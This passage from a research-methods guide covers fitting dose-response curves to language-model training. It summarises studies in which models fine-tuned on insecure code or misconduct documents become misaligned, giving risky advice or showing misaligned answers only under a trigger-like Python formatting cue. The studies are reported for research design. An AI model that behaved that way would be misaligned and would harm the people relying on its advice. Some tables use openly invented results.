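R₀ is the response with no value data, and R_max is the level at which the curve flattens. D₅₀ is the dose that produces half the total change, and h sets the steepness. The Hill curve comes from pharmacology. Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, call it the log-logistic model and describe it as by far the most used in dose-response work. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) fits the same S-shape to language models' benchmark scores, plotted against the logarithm of training tokens, to find where each ability appears.

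In the next example, all three curves give 35% at 100 scenarios and 65% at 1,000. The model makes the favoured choice 25% of the time without any value data. The Hill curve has an R_max of 85%, a D₅₀ of 500 and an h of 1. The threshold is at 46 scenarios.

| Scenarios | Log-linear | Hill | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Undefined | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 26% | 25% |
| 100 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
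| 300 | 49% | 48% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 82% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 125% | 85% | 125% |

Between 100 and 1,000 scenarios, the curves differ by less than two points. No realistic number of runs in that range could distinguish them, so the useful doses are at the extremes.

The log-linear formula fits the middle of a curve well but the ends badly. Here it predicts that ten scenarios would leave the model worse than no training, and that 100,000 would take it past 100%. Because zero has no logarithm, some analysts add a small constant to every dose, but the choice of constant affects the fit. Ritz and colleagues' software leaves a dose of zero unchanged, which works because the Hill formula doesn't need its logarithm.

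If the data doesn't reach the plateau, the Hill formula will fit about equally well with many pairs of R_max and D₅₀, and the software may report one pair as if it were well determined. The team can use the zero-dose runs to fix R₀, which leaves three parameters to estimate. Ritz and colleagues suggest estimating the logarithm of D₅₀ instead of D₅₀ when there are fewer than 15 to 20 data points. A plateau may also appear because scores on the test can't go any higher, as earlier sections explained.

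A threshold is the easiest shape to infer by mistake, because a small effect is hard to distinguish from none. At 46 scenarios, the Hill curve in this example is only 5 points above the baseline, while the threshold curve is still at the baseline. If runs have a standard deviation of 7 points, a team would need about 15 runs at that dose for a good chance of detecting the difference. A steep Hill curve can also look like a threshold.

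Researchers who look carefully for a threshold sometimes find gradual change. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) tested a theory that learners abruptly give up a grammatical rule once it has too many exceptions. The researchers varied the number of examples, the share of exceptions and the number of epochs, and averaged over several small models for each dataset. Accuracy declined gradually as exceptions increased, with no significant drop at the predicted point. An earlier study had reported a sudden internal change that predicted the onset of emergent misalignment, but Rao and colleagues could not reproduce it consistently.

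None of the three formulas can fit a response that rises and then falls. *Leveraging ontologies to predict biological activity of chemicals across genes* (2025) notes that the standard curves in toxicology, including Hill, generally can't capture such responses. Ritz and colleagues describe versions with an extra parameter that can fit them, but these need more doses. A team that fits only a Hill curve will see a plateau where the response has started to fall.

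### A sweep that turned around

O'Brien and colleagues found a reversal of this kind when they varied the number of documents about the "quarantine" context. They trained nine copies of a 120-billion-parameter model on 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens of these documents. Each copy had the same later training as the main experiment's model. The table shows misalignment scores outside the quarantine context; lower scores are better.

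| Midtraining documents | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| 300 million tokens, main experiment | 21% | 17% |
| 300 million tokens, size sweep | 26% | 19% |
| 1.8 billion tokens, size sweep | 38% | 26% |

Ten million tokens had little effect. Both rates were lowest at 300 million tokens and higher at 1.8 billion, although broader misalignment stayed about level until after 750 million. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that each document teaches the model both what misconduct looks like and that it belongs only in the quarantine context. Models are often poor at learning restrictions from documents, so at high doses they may learn the misconduct better than the restriction.

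The reversal may be real, but the evidence is weaker than nine data points with small error bars would suggest. The error bars come from fine-tuning each midtrained model on five versions of the risky advice, in styles such as German and Shakespearean English. For a claim about midtraining dose, those five models count as one observation because they all start from the same midtrained model. The only repeated dose is 300 million tokens, where the sweep's model and the main experiment's model differ by 5 points on risky advice and 2 on the broader tests. The increases between 300 million and 1.8 billion tokens are larger, at 12 and 7 points. But a single pair of runs gives a very rough estimate of noise, and the lowest of nine noisy results is probably low partly by chance.

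The two 300-million-token models differed much more after reinforcement learning. The one from the sweep was far less effective at keeping bad conduct inside the quarantine context. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that success in that setting is partly random and that corpus size does not determine it.

The number of training steps probably changed as well. At about a million tokens per step, the documents alone would fill 10 steps at the lowest dose and 1,700 at the highest. The researchers held the other settings fixed, so they did not adjust the learning rate for longer runs.

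The number of scenarios, however, may not have changed. To generate the documents, the researchers wrote 500 behaviours for each of three topics, each with its own situation and harm, and combined them with 100 types of document. At roughly 570 tokens per document, 10 million tokens is about 17,500 documents, or 12 for each of the 1,500 behaviours. If the extra documents used the same behaviours, 1.8 billion tokens would include about 2,100 documents for each, and all nine models would have had the same dose in scenarios. The large improvement between 10 million and 300 million tokens would then have to come from more documents per behaviour, more tokens or more steps, which would be evidence against using scenarios as the only unit.

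### Questions that disagree with the average

A dose-response curve for values is usually an average over many test questions, and results can differ considerably between questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. They asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. Python formatting resembles the coding data, so it can bring out what the model learned from that data.

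| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Average misalignment rose steadily with the share of insecure code. Without the formatting instruction, it stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every share up to 90%, so a team that used only the plain questions would have found almost no dose response.

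On some questions, however, such as one in which the model is granted a single wish, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. On others, it appeared suddenly above some share. To check whether the peak on the wish question was noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%. The 95% intervals for the peak and the low point did not overlap. Intervals based on six runs tend to be too narrow, but noise is still an unlikely explanation.

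Averaging can also hide thresholds. Suppose the rate of misaligned answers to each of eight questions jumps from 0% to 100%, the first at a 10% share of bad data, the next at 20%, and so on up to 80%. The average rises by 12.5 points at each step and looks like a straight line, though no question's rate rises gradually. A different set of questions would give a different curve.

Sampling more answers per question is not a substitute for using more questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* looked for pairs of runs in which the model that had learned its bad training data better was less misaligned. With 24 questions, the largest such reversal was 16 to 17 points, even with 100 answers per question. With more than 200 questions, it was 2 to 5 points.

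Analysts should show a curve for each question, or for each kind of dilemma if there are hundreds of questions. They should also report whether the main result holds without the most responsive questions. For safety, one question with a sharp threshold may matter more than a gentle rise in the average.

### A design for fewer runs

The full design takes a lot of compute for large models. O'Brien and colleagues used about 690 GPU-hours to train each 120-billion-parameter model, so 24 models would take more than 16,000 GPU-hours, and the version with epochs would take twice that. A team can halve the compute by training on four of the eight datasets, chosen so that each value of each factor appears twice.

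| Scenarios | Tellings per scenario | Tokens per telling | Tokens | Favoured choice in the invented results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 500 | 50,000 | 30% |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 2 million | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2 million | 53% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 5 million | 60% |

These four results give coefficients of 0.97 for scenarios, 0.28 for tellings and −0.01 for length, almost the same as those from the full design. The smaller design needs fewer runs, but it can't separate the effect of one factor from an interaction between the other two. For example, if extra tellings helped only when there were few scenarios, that would appear as an effect of length. The team can guard against this by running the other four datasets later if the first results look odd. Three runs per dataset and three with no value data make 15 in total.

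With only six runs, the best choice is a single comparison between 100 scenarios told ten times each and 1,000 scenarios told once, with all tellings the same length. The two datasets have the same number of documents and tokens, so the comparison directly tests whether new scenarios help more than retellings. In the invented results with 500-token tellings, the difference in log-odds is 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 1.26. This shows that new scenarios help more, but the interval is too wide to establish how much more.

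Three runs at each of two doses are usually more informative than one run at each of six, because without repeats there is no way to tell a bend in the curve from noise.

Training smaller models is another way to save money, provided the pilot repeats the value data as often as the full run will, but a model can be too small to show an effect. Baines and colleagues tried a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with 1 million, 5 million and 50 million tokens of midtraining, and none of these doses changed its behaviour. A pilot on this model would have produced a flat curve in every unit, so it's worth checking that the highest dose has a clear effect before paying for the rest of the sweep.
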